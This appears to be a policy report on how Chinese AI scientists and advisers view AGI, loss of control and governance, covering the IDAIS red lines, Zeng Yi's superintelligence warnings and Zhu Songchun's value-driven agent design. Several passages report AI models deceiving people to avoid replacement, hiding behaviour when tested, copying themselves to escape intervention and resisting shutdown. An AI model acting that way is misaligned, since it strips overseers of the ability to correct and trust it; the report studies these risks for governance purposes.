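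On 30 April 2026 Xue spoke in Washington at a meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders organised. He said that countries had tried to deal with AI's dangers, but "not enough and not very effective", and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the slowness of governments and geopolitical rivalry. His Tsinghua institute, I-AIIG, published a transcript of his answers as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). I-AIIG's separate summary, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), says that all four speakers considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome if nobody acts. Xue doesn't say this in the transcript, though he runs the institute and could have corrected the summary.

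In an interview with *People's Daily* at the end of July, which Pekingnology (2026) translated, he divided AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. He called loss of control the most concerning and said that it had already begun to emerge. He insisted that humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems. He also described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become, and called this "a stage that must be avoided."

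Gao Wen and his co-authors described the same danger in 2021, but Gao left it out when he wrote for the same newspaper in February 2025. Xue's interview makes it harder to argue that the party's main newspaper excludes the subject. But Xi had spoken publicly of loss of control two weeks before the interview, and had raised it at a Politburo session in January in relation to future technologies in general, so by July Xue could safely discuss it. The timing doesn't support the idea that the interview influenced Xi. The earlier paper and the Washington meeting, however, show that Xue was willing to be associated with the concern before Xi's July speech.

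MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Xue among Chinese scientists who have expressed concern about the "deadly potential of superhuman AI". MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns against building superintelligence and has an interest in finding Chinese allies. The paper in *Science* gives MIRI's description some support, but Xue talks about control in his recent statements and doesn't predict extinction.

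He is also sceptical of forecasts that AGI will arrive within two or three years and make trillions of dollars of growth inevitable. In a speech published in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he objected to the assumption that technology decides everything. AI could read some medical scans better than doctors several years ago, but hospitals still had to settle who was responsible for mistakes. Regulators in California told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for motorways, but that they expected drivers' unions to hold the lorries back. He compared today's language models to the engines of early cars, which changed society only after governments built roads and introduced licences and traffic laws.

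This argument is about how fast AI will spread, and it leaves open when AGI will arrive. A model could match people at nearly every task while hospitals and haulage firms were still arguing about liability. The comparison with cars also works badly for loss of control because a capable AI, unlike a parked car, could be dangerous inside the laboratory that built it, before anyone had adopted it. Xue's two positions are compatible, but only because the self-improvement he wants to avoid doesn't depend on society's cooperation.

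### Can agile governance deal with a mistake that nobody can undo?

Agile governance is Xue's general approach to regulating fast-changing technology. In Washington, he said governments should act quickly with imperfect rules and update them later. He also said officials and companies should stop trying to outwit each other and work on risks together, and that the state should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge would be enough, unless there is a clear danger to the public. According to Xue, China began with principles, then passed basic laws on data and cybersecurity, and then wrote specific rules for new products such as chatbots.

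His advice on AI agents shows how this works. At the China Development Forum in March 2026, he cited a study that found security problems in 36.8% of 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular agent program. According to the organisers' summary, he wanted regulators to move from checking what AI says to checking what it does. He also wanted engineers to limit each agent's permissions and monitor it throughout, so that people could verify its actions and intervene. A bad add-on does limited damage, and regulators can learn from it and tighten the rules.

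The method is much less suited to a disaster that happens once, because if an AI permanently escapes control, nobody can revise the rule that failed to stop it. Xue seems aware of this, since he told *People's Daily* that past experience can't solve the new problems and that preparing in advance is essential. The 2019 clause on more advanced AI reflects the same idea by calling for research before the risks appear. But the committee didn't assign the research to anyone, set a deadline, or define a level of danger at which developers should stop.

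A critic could call all of this standard phrasing, since Chinese documents on technology routinely promise safety and control. CSET notes that the 2021 norms include no means of enforcement and no penalties for violations. A company could ignore the sentence on human control without breaking any law.

One reply is Xue's sequence, in which principles come first and binding rules grow out of them. In 2020 he said that more companies had written internal policies based on the principles but that they needed to do more, particularly on privacy, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*. The ethics rules of April 2026 are better evidence for this sequence. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes a system in which institutions have the main responsibility for reviewing their own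 work. An earlier draft, summarised in Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* (2026), singled out highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at stake. The draft called for follow-up reviews at least once a year, or every six months for projects that outside experts had to re-examine.

So the critic is right about the norms of 2021, but less so about Chinese policy since then. Still, a yearly review is slow for AI. If a developer releases a new version every six weeks, eight or nine could appear between reviews, unless a major change triggers an extra review. A committee inside the company may also be reluctant to stop its employer's most important project.

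Xue doesn't claim the problem is solved. In his July speech, he said he wanted values such as transparency to become measurable, enforceable requirements instead of slogans. In an October 2026 article, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, he repeated the sentence on human control from his committee's norms, word for word, as a basic principle for all countries. He also wrote that safety principles lack technical support and are hard to turn into rules that anyone can check. He called this a question of survival, not an academic one, now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find large numbers of security flaws by themselves. He proposed that countries start by recognising one another's safety tests, and that China and the United States warn each other about risks in their most advanced models.

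## Advisers who expect general AI soon and warn of losing control

Xue Lan is sceptical that AGI will arrive in two or three years. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in July 2025 that AGI was coming faster than people had expected. Yao, his Tsinghua colleague Zhang Yaqin, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have for years asked governments to limit what AI may do. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory associates with them and has better access to leaders than any of them, but he has said less in public about machines escaping control. Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhou all treat very powerful AI as a real prospect, though they rarely say what year they expect it.

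### Yao: software without guarantees

Yao (Yao Qizhi in Mandarin) taught at American universities before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. He is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and works on the theory of computation, the study of what computers can and can't do.

His main worry comes from that field. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports his view that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine will sort every list correctly, including lists nobody has tried. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Engineers can only test it on examples and hope that the next case is similar.

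Yao also mentioned that several experts expect AI to become smarter than people, and therefore hard to control, once AGI arrives. A missing proof is a problem for any AI system, even one that only reads X-rays, but it becomes a danger to humanity if the system is also very capable and pursues the wrong goal. Yao and Zhang, like Xue, co-signed the 2024 paper in *Science* that describes how this might happen. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, AI systems could copy themselves across servers around the world to avoid human intervention.

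Yao's remarks at the World AI Conference in July 2026 were more mixed. He said that AI in five years would be completely different from today's, China Newsweek reported. *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具* (胡, 2026) covers another session, where he said he expected scientific research to change beyond recognition within two or three years. But he also said that AI couldn't replace a scientist like Einstein in the foreseeable future, because large models can't yet create concepts or see the abstract problem behind a concrete one. He predicted that people would tire of ordinary AI and that AI running on quantum computers would take over the headlines, which is an odd forecast from anyone who expects superintelligence within the decade.

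In the same talk, Yao argued that some limits on AI are permanent. He said that AI, however much data it has, is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it can't solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Yao is right, but this limit offers little protection against losing control of AI. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the halting problem either, so a machine could surpass them at everything without contradicting Turing's theorem.

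The theorem may matter more as a problem for safety. A closely related result, Rice's theorem, rules out any general method for checking whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way, such as never sending data to an outside server. Engineers can still prove properties of programs designed to allow such proofs, but today's large models aren't designed that way.

Yao's other example was encryption. He said mathematicians had proved some systems secure against attack by any computer, including AI, and that knowing such limits was essential for keeping AI under control. The proof for ElGamal, the system he named, assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard, but a large quantum computer could solve that problem. Even with perfect encryption, an attacker could look for a bug in the software or trick an employee into handing over the key.

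Yao's best-known contact with the leadership was an exchange of letters in 2024. He had written to Xi about his 20 years of teaching and research in China, according to Xinhua (2024). In a reply dated 11 June, Xi praised Yao's patriotism and asked him to keep training talented people and to help China become self-reliant in science. Xi didn't mention AI. Three months earlier, Yao had signed a call for international limits on AI, which evidently hadn't lost him Xi's favour. The letter is good evidence of Yao's standing, but it doesn't show that he and Xi have ever discussed AI's dangers.

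### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

That call came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists work for a few days to agree on a joint statement. Yao and Zhang convened the first in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and UC Berkeley's Stuart Russell, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

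Zhang was president of the internet company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He sounds less alarmed than Bengio or Russell. In June 2026 he told the business outlet Waves that AI doesn't have to imitate people or surpass them. Engineers who followed this advice would avoid much of the danger, but it can't stop another laboratory from aiming higher. In November he was still warning against looking only at AI's opportunities and ignoring its risks, judging by the headline of an interview carried by NetEase, *张亚勤院士：任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险* (2026). His most specific demands are in the joint statements.

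The table is based on the organisers' lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Signatories among the four | Main requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
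| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng | Red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zeng | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, money for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang | Compulsory safety checks, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Yao and Zhang; possibly others | Defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

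Zhang attended the Venice meeting but isn't on its list of signatories. Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted. Two of the laboratory's researchers are on that meeting's list, but he isn't.

The Beijing red lines dealt mainly with what a machine might do by itself. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and that none should "unduly increase its power and influence". Other lines covered an AI deceiving its makers, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks. The rule on self-improvement could still let a company automate most of its research, because a company that asks its model to help design the next one has given both approval and help. The rule on power would also need a definition of "unduly" before anyone could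 enforce it.

By the time of the Shanghai meeting, the signatories thought the danger had begun to appear. They wrote that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and gave examples of deception.

The London text shifted its focus from AI itself to the people who might use it. In the full version, published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026), the signatories predicted that within a year, people or groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had before. This is the most precise forecast Yao and Zhang have signed in this series. The signatories wrote that leading AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and noted that AI had overtaken PhD-level experts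 at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

Their requests were also more practical than before. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted these levels set in a legal compact as well as in voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get new models first, to repair weaknesses. They also asked developers to look into removing dangerous biology from training data, and wanted companies that make DNA to order to be required to screen orders. They mentioned loss of control near the end, among the later risks that the trouble in cybersecurity should warn people about.

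Only the emphasis has changed, since the 2024 red lines already covered weapons and cyberattacks. Misuse had become more urgent by 2026, and it's probably an easier subject for diplomacy. Beijing and Washington may refuse to slow their own laboratories, but neither wants terrorists to be able to shut down its power grid. Some of the measures against misuse would also help against a runaway AI. For example, a laboratory that screens its DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one whether a person or a machine placed it.

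Yao and Zhang signed even though one of the requests is awkward for China. The signatories wrote that delays matter especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release. According to Song and Chen, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, pointed out at the 2025 Shanghai conference that China's leading models are open and most of America's aren't. A rule on open weights would therefore affect Chinese companies more, and it would conflict with Sun Ninghui's hope of spreading Chinese technology through open systems.

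The stakes are given as trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, but as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. Neither set of figures should be taken as an estimate.

The dialogues have reached Chinese officials, but it is hard to tell how senior those officials are. According to the organisers, participants presented the red lines to senior officials after the Beijing meeting, and the officials were enthusiastic. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai. The organisers don't name the officials, and they have an interest in showing that the meetings matter. One of the officials in Shanghai may have been Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that he met Geoffrey Hinton and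 other experts on 24 July 2025, while the dialogue was under way. It describes the experts as guests of the World AI Conference and doesn't mention the dialogue, so this may have been a separate meeting.

### Zeng Yi on AGI and superintelligence

Zeng heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* printed his conversation with one of its commentators, Peng Fei, about why the world was worried about superintelligence. Peng began with an October 2025 statement, signed by many well-known people, that called for a pause in developing superintelligence.

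Zeng defined AGI as an information-processing tool that can widely apply what it learns and approaches or reaches human intelligence. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect, and people would regard it as close to a living thing. He expected it to develop its own consciousness, with thoughts and actions that people would struggle to understand and control. He hoped it would be "super-altruistic" but asked what would happen if it were "super-evil".

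The distinction between AGI as a tool and superintelligence as a new kind of being is politically convenient, because it lets China build the first while calling for restraint on the second. But Zeng's own examples weaken it. He said that today's large language models had deceived people to avoid being replaced, and had hidden bad behaviour when they realised they were being tested. If AGI already does this, he added, superintelligence would be even more worrying. So he seems to count current models as AGI, or close to it, and they already show some of the behaviour he fears. China Daily left the passage on deception out of its English excerpts, which makes his worry look more speculative than it does in Chinese.

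The line between AGI and superintelligence could also disappear in practice. An AGI that matched the best human researchers could work on improving AI, and its makers might arrive at superintelligence without deciding to build it. A pause on superintelligence would then have to limit some kinds of AGI research too.

Peng raised the optimists' argument that people had learned to manage the upheaval caused by earlier technologies. Zeng answered that superintelligence couldn't be compared with any earlier tool because it might think for itself. He feared that its abilities could magnify a small difference between its goals and human values into a disaster. For example, a program that slightly undervalues clean water would do limited harm advising one farm, but might ruin rivers if it ran a country's agriculture. Zeng also thought that AI would inevitably pick up bad human behaviour from the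 internet text it trains on.

Zeng wanted safety to be part of a model's "genes", so that nobody could delete it or weaken it to improve performance. For ordinary problems such as privacy leaks, he recommended repeatedly attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again. He doubted that the current method of teaching values would work on superintelligence. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. He didn't explain his doubt, but a good reason for it is that people can't reliably rate work they don't understand, so they may reward answers that are merely convincing.

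His alternative is for a superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, which is more a hope than a method. Even if it worked, people would have trouble telling real altruism from a good imitation, particularly if the machine could recognise a test. A machine with its own morality might also refuse human orders it thought were wrong.

Zeng later put more emphasis on human control. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he said there was still a risk of AI replacing people and driving them to extinction, because people had not yet found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) also reports him saying that nobody can ever build a mathematically safe AI, so people should never let AI make decisions for them. In this account, people lose control partly by handing it to AI, starting with the agents they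 trust to act for them.

Taken literally, the rule is too strict. Human doctors and pilots aren't mathematically safe either, and an AI that made fewer mistakes could save lives. The rule makes more sense for irreversible decisions, such as launching a weapon, or when one flawed model would make the same mistake in millions of places at once.

Zeng also called in *People's Daily* for an effective international body to coordinate AI governance, and said it was better to slow down a little than to rush into an irreversible disaster. He criticised the race between countries, while Peng said that some developed countries were going as fast as they could. The party's main newspaper thus printed a direct warning about superintelligence three weeks before the January session at which Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo. It is unclear whether the editors were ahead of the leadership or already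 knew its thinking.

### What Chinese respondents thought in 2021

Two other research centres that Zeng directed had earlier surveyed people about strong AI. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Zeng and Sun, reports the results. The online survey ran from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and received 1,032 valid replies to its 13 questions. About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or developers. Another 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest in other jobs. The researchers also invited experts through scientific societies, and 63 respondents held academic honours.

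| Opinion | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People should develop strong AI | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses a risk to human existence | 68% | 72% |
| People are willing to live in harmony with strong AI | 69% | 76% |
| Strong AI can live in harmony with people | 69% | 69% |

More than 76% of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI was possible, as did 81% of the respondents with honours. Only about 5% of those with honours thought autonomous AI could reach human level by 2030, while 21% thought it would not get beyond the level of a fruit fly.

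The first two rows of the table show that 77% of respondents want strong AI and 68% think it threatens human existence, so at least 45% (77 + 68 − 100) must hold both views. These views don't necessarily conflict, because the survey didn't ask how likely the disaster was. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have answered yes.

In Zeng and Sun's survey, the most popular answer for when strong AI would arrive was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Altogether, 89% of respondents chose a date, and about 11% didn't expect strong AI ever to arrive. Zeng and Sun write that around 90% thought strong AI more promising after 2120, and compare this with a foreign survey in which experts gave dates by which they were 90% confident of human-level AI. But the 89% in their data includes everyone who chose any date, even the earliest option.

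The survey's respondents may also not be typical of Chinese scientists, because the researchers spread it partly through friends and WeChat. They defined strong AI as AGI and superintelligence together, which Zeng separated in 2026. Some respondents may have wanted the first and feared the second, but the results don't show how many. Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing strong AI would go against the majority's wishes, and that research on its ethics should start before it arrives.

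### Zhou Bowen in Shanghai

Zhou's public position is more cautious. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, he said that development and safety were equally important and called for research on "endogenous safety", according to Song and Chen. They explain this as protection built into a system, like a body's immune system, rather than added outside it, like a firewall. Zhou also wanted a global governance framework, because the safety of each depends on the safety of all. Built-in protection is useful against attackers, but if training has given the model a bad goal, an external barrier would still be necessary, because protection that comes from the same training is less reliable.

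On 25 August 2026, Zhou lectured the leaders of Shanghai's Communist Party committee at a study session that Chen Jining chaired. The lecture's title referred to studying Xi's remarks on AI and making Shanghai a centre for AI development and governance. The fullest public account, from the business news outlet Yicai, summarises the lecture in one sentence. According to Yicai, Zhou analysed trends in technology, industry and global governance, and made suggestions on scientific research, infrastructure, new uses for AI, regulation, training, and balancing development with safety.

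Most of the account is about Chen's speech. Chen asked officials to act with urgency and listed six areas of work. The fifth was safety, which included research on safety technology, supervision that varies with risk, and faster work on testing standards. The account doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, although Xi had spoken of loss of control in the same city five weeks earlier and Chen praised that speech. It gives no forecast from Zhou and no description of what could go wrong.

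Zhou may still have talked about all of this. Unlike the Politburo's readouts, the account lists the topics of his suggestions. But it is better evidence of what the city wanted its officials to do after the lecture than of what Zhou told them.

### How close they are to the leadership

None of the four is known to have lectured the Politburo on AI. Zhou has come closest, with audiences in February and August 2026 that included at least four Politburo members: Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang, Zhang Guoqing and Chen. By that measure he is one of the best-connected AI scientists in China, but his public warnings are the mildest of the four. Yao has received a letter from Xi, and his Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute helped to organise an official side event at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Zeng has had a page in *People's Daily*, a place on the science ministry's governance committee and a seat on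 a United Nations advisory body. Zhang's influence seems to come mainly through universities, industry and the dialogues.

People with firmer official positions share their concern, which makes it less marginal. Xue Lan signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and Huang Tiejun signed the one from Beijing. Wei Kai, who runs the AI institute within Yu Xiaohui's CAICT, signed the one from Shanghai. Gao Wen endorsed similar arguments in 2021.

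Even Zheng Nanning, whose published work is mostly about making machines more capable and reliable, has raised the danger at least once. *Special Edition*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that at the July 2025 conference he warned of losing control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. Song and Chen's summary of his remarks doesn't include this warning, and the newsletter gives it only a sentence, so it's hard to tell how much he emphasized it. He gave it three months after his April lecture to the Politburo, which makes it more plausible, though far from certain, that he told the members something similar.

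## General AI as a national project: Zhu Songchun and the proposals at the Two Sessions

Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi want governments to limit what powerful AI may do, while Zhu Songchun of Peking University wants the Chinese state to build it. At the Two Sessions in 2023, Zhu asked for a "two bombs, one satellite" effort on AGI. Scientists and company heads have made many other requests at the meetings, including for computing power, subsidies and safety laws. Very few of these requests have received a public answer. National policy has come closest to Zhu's request in the 2026–2030 plan, which includes a line about exploring routes to AGI.

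### What happens to a proposal

Deputies to the National People's Congress (NPC) can submit bills or suggestions. A bill needs the support of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies, according to the NPC's rules of procedure (National People's Congress, 2021). A suggestion needs only one deputy, and most suggestions go to State Council agencies, according to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024).

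The Standing Committee's office sends each suggestion to the ministry or other organisation responsible for the subject. That organisation must study it and reply within three months, or six at the latest. Deputies who are unhappy with the reply can object, and the office then asks the same organisation, or the one above it, to reconsider the suggestion. Pekingnology's *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* quotes the rule in full.

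An organisation that receives a deputy's suggestion must reply to it but can reject it. *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (Cao, 2025) reports that deputies made 9,160 suggestions in 2025, which went to 211 organisations, and that every deputy got a reply on schedule. A reply is therefore no sign that a suggestion succeeded.

The CPPCC's procedure is similar. Members, political parties, official mass organisations and the CPPCC's own committees can submit proposals. A committee screens them, and the organisation that handles an accepted proposal must reply in writing. These details come from Guizhou province's CPPCC rules, which follow the national ones. According to an article on Beijing Jiaotong University's news site, nearly 2,000 national members submitted more than 5,000 proposals in one year, and the CPPCC publishes suggested topics and briefs members on matters of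 concern. A member who asks for something the leadership already favours may therefore have got the idea from those topics or briefings.

Proposals can still be useful to officials. Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie (2021), in *以协商实现治理*, studied the proposals that Shanghai's CPPCC posted on its website between 2012 and 2020. They concluded that proposals help collect opinions and identify workable measures, but that their quality is uneven and some groups and subjects dominate.

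The full texts of proposals at the Two Sessions are rarely public. In *Two Sessions on AI*, her survey of the 2024 meetings, Nancy Yu notes that outsiders have to rely on Chinese news coverage, which is often based on interviews with the proposers. The coverage therefore shows what proposers want to be seen asking for, which may differ from what a ministry has accepted.

### Zhu's argument for a national programme

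Zhu earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and became known for his work in computer vision and statistics. He spent 28 years in the United States and worked for much of his career at the University of California, Los Angeles. He returned to China in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

In his 2023 proposal, Zhu called AGI the strategic high ground of international competition in science and technology for the next 10 to 20 years, according to a report translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. He compared its influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology, and expected it to disrupt military affairs, industry, the way governments run society, and "cognitive confrontation", a term for contests over what people believe. Six months earlier, he said, many Chinese experts had thought AGI was unreachable,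 but ChatGPT had made it seem close. Microsoft was putting billions of dollars into OpenAI, and he feared that America's lead would grow. He asked the state to plan groups of laboratories, companies and investment funds that would cover every stage of AGI development and stay under Chinese control.

The comparison with the bomb is a good argument for urgency but a weaker guide to organising the work. When China started its nuclear programme, other countries had already exploded bombs, so its leaders knew that a bomb was possible and what success would look like. Researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. A state that concentrates its money on one project also has to choose a method, and might choose the wrong one.

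Zhu seems to accept part of this objection. In a January 2025 interview published by a state-run news site (Yuan 2025, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*), he said that no single path leads to general AI. He called the 2023 "Battle of the Hundred Models", in which Chinese companies rushed out imitations of ChatGPT, a waste of resources. He also said that the United States had promoted a story that other countries can't overcome the barriers of data, computing power and chips. In his view, this story raised American technology companies' share prices and sapped everyone else's confidence. He said China should "play Go", looking at the whole board instead of fighting for each isolated win.

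If China can't buy enough advanced chips, a method that needs fewer of them is worth more to China than to the United States. That is a sensible reason for the state to fund alternatives even if each is unlikely to work, but it isn't evidence that any particular one will. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model later that month, and a feature in *Science*, reprinted in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, called this good news for Zhu. DeepSeek's success supports his belief in better algorithms, but its model is a large language model, the kind of AI he wants to move beyond.

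His language also changes with the leadership's. At a press event during the 2024 meetings, he called AGI a typical "new quality productive force", CGTN (2024) reported. Xi had introduced that phrase the previous September for growth driven by technological breakthroughs. A year earlier, Zhu had compared AGI to the atomic bomb. He may have believed both descriptions, but he borrowed the second from Xi.

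### "Small data, big tasks"

Zhu helped to create the data-driven approach he now criticises. According to the *Science* feature, he built the first large collection of labelled images in 2005 at a research institute in China. He later decided that bigger collections would not produce real intelligence. He compares calling today's models intelligent to calling a phone "smart" because it has many functions.

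His alternative is "small data, big tasks". A system should learn from few examples and then handle a wide range of work, because it understands causes, physical objects and people's intentions. For example, a child who has seen one drawer open will try the handle of a cupboard, and may guess that an adult with full hands wants it open. Zhu thinks a machine needs a cognitive architecture to do this, a designed set of parts for perceiving, reasoning, learning and wanting things, rather than one network that learns everything from data.

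In the interview he named three marks of general AI: it can complete unlimited tasks, not only those its makers listed; it can find tasks for itself; and its own values drive its decisions. The second comes from a Chinese expression for people who see what needs doing without being told.

The design has two parts. *V* is the system's values, which Zhu calls its "heart", and *U* is its knowledge of how the physical and social world works, which he calls "principle". *V* drives *U*. Put simply, and not in Zhu's own notation, let *s* be the present situation, *a* a possible action and *c*(*a*) the effort it takes. *U* predicts the situation *s′* that would follow. The agent gives itself the task when

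*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*) > *c*(*a*)

Suppose a household robot sees spilled milk. It scores a dirty floor at 4, a clean floor at 10, and the effort of wiping at 2. The gain of 6 is larger than the effort, so the robot wipes the floor without being asked.

The design could go wrong under the same rule. If *V* rewards tidiness but gives no weight to a half-finished jigsaw, the robot will put the jigsaw back in its box. If *V* gives a high value to completing tasks, the robot also has a reason to avoid being switched off. A chatbot that waits for instructions has fewer chances to act on a mistaken goal. Gao Wen signed a 2021 paper recommending that AGI serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, nearly the opposite of what Zhu is building.

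Zhu presents explicit values as a safety feature. In principle they could be, because engineers could inspect and correct a separate value function, whereas a large language model's values are spread through billions of numbers. But this advantage depends on keeping *V* simple enough to read. Human values are complicated, and a function that captured them might be as hard to understand as the models Zhu criticises. *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes him on the "safe development" of AGI, but the danger he describes in these proposals and interviews is that China might come second.

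Zhu links the design to Confucian philosophy, the source of the terms "heart" and "principle". He cites the school of Wang Yangming, which he summarises as holding that the reality we see comes from the perceptions of our minds. He calls the mechanism of intelligence "subjective idealism", which is unusual for a prominent adviser in a state whose official philosophy is materialist. The philosophy may help explain why he starts with values, but engineers could test a two-part design without accepting it.

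CSET's translation of the interview renders 通用人工智能 as "general purpose AI". "AGI" is the better translation in Zhu's case, because his institute uses "Artificial General Intelligence" as the English term and his programme centres on resemblance to human cognition.

### The institute and Tong Tong

BIGAI is a non-profit institute in Beijing's university district. The city and the ministries of science and education have supported it from the start, according to the institute's 2026 brochure, *迈向通用人工智能*. Zhu set up special AGI classes for undergraduates at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University founded a national key laboratory for general AI, and the education ministry backed a doctoral programme that BIGAI runs with other universities.

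Its best-known product is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl in a virtual home that infers what people want and sets its own tasks. BIGAI calls it the world's first general intelligent agent and showed it at a technology forum in Beijing in April 2024. The program combines neural networks with probability calculations and symbolic logic. According to Global Times (2024), Zhu said in March 2024 that Tong Tong had the complete neural and value system of a three- or four-year-old child. The 2026 brochure puts it at the level of a five- or six-year-old.

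BIGAI designed the test behind such claims, the Tong Test, which borrows from developmental tests for infants and has five levels. It covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, and assesses an agent's values separately, which is more informative than a single score. It also tests whether an agent can find its own tasks, which is useful because ordinary benchmarks supply them. But the same team built the test, the simulated world and the agent, and a simulation leaves out much of what a real five-year-old copes with, such as slippery objects and unpredictable people. Tong Tong is therefore reasonable evidence that Zhu's architecture runs, but it only weakly supports the claim that the agent matches a child.

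The brochure also lists uses in more than 20 industries, but many of these uses are narrow. One system detects leaks in aluminium plants by sound, with over 90% accuracy, and another helps teachers in over 100 schools prepare lessons. These may be good products, but a company that isn't pursuing AGI could sell them too.

The institute's larger ambition is to simulate societies of up to ten billion human, digital and robotic agents. Zhu told Yuan that such simulators could allow experiments in the social sciences and help China find suitable ways to govern. Officials could find the simulators attractive whether or not AGI arrives.

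BIGAI also works on safety. It helps run a Beijing laboratory on AI safety and standards, and in 2024 it took part in a Ministry of Public Security cyber-defence exercise with a tool that attacks large models to find their weaknesses. It has a cooperation agreement with CAICT, the institute that Yu Xiaohui heads.

### Four years of requests

In 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, most of the AI requests at the Two Sessions were about catching up. Liu Qingfeng, an NPC deputy and chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, asked for national platforms, running entirely on Chinese hardware, that would give laboratories and start-ups computing power and data for large language models. Zhou Hongyi, a CPPCC member and founder of the cybersecurity company 360, wanted large companies to team up with research institutes, as Microsoft had with OpenAI, and asked for national open-source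 projects. Kou Gang, a professor of big data, asked for one national computing network and for legal red lines on generative AI. Li Tao, the founder of the internet company Apus, thought catching up could take 10 to 20 years because China lacked advanced chips, according to *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (Feng, 2023).

By 2024 most delegates had shifted their attention to using AI in industry, and Nancy Yu found that they regarded AGI as a distant goal. Liu, the main exception, asked the state for a national AGI development plan to build on its 2017 AI plan, China Trade News (2024) reported. The new plan would cover computing power, shared data, testing standards, long-term research, training, law and ethics. Liu estimated that iFlytek's model could match GPT-4 within six months, but that GPT-5 might then put China more than a year behind. He estimated that a well-organised national effort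 could close the gap in one or two years.

Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member from Sun Ninghui's institute, also invoked "two bombs, one satellite" that year. He wanted state-coordinated teams to build a "sovereign" large model, because companies were spreading scarce computing power over too many projects. Zhang used the same slogan as Zhu, but he was calling for a Chinese language model, which is a different scientific approach from Zhu's.

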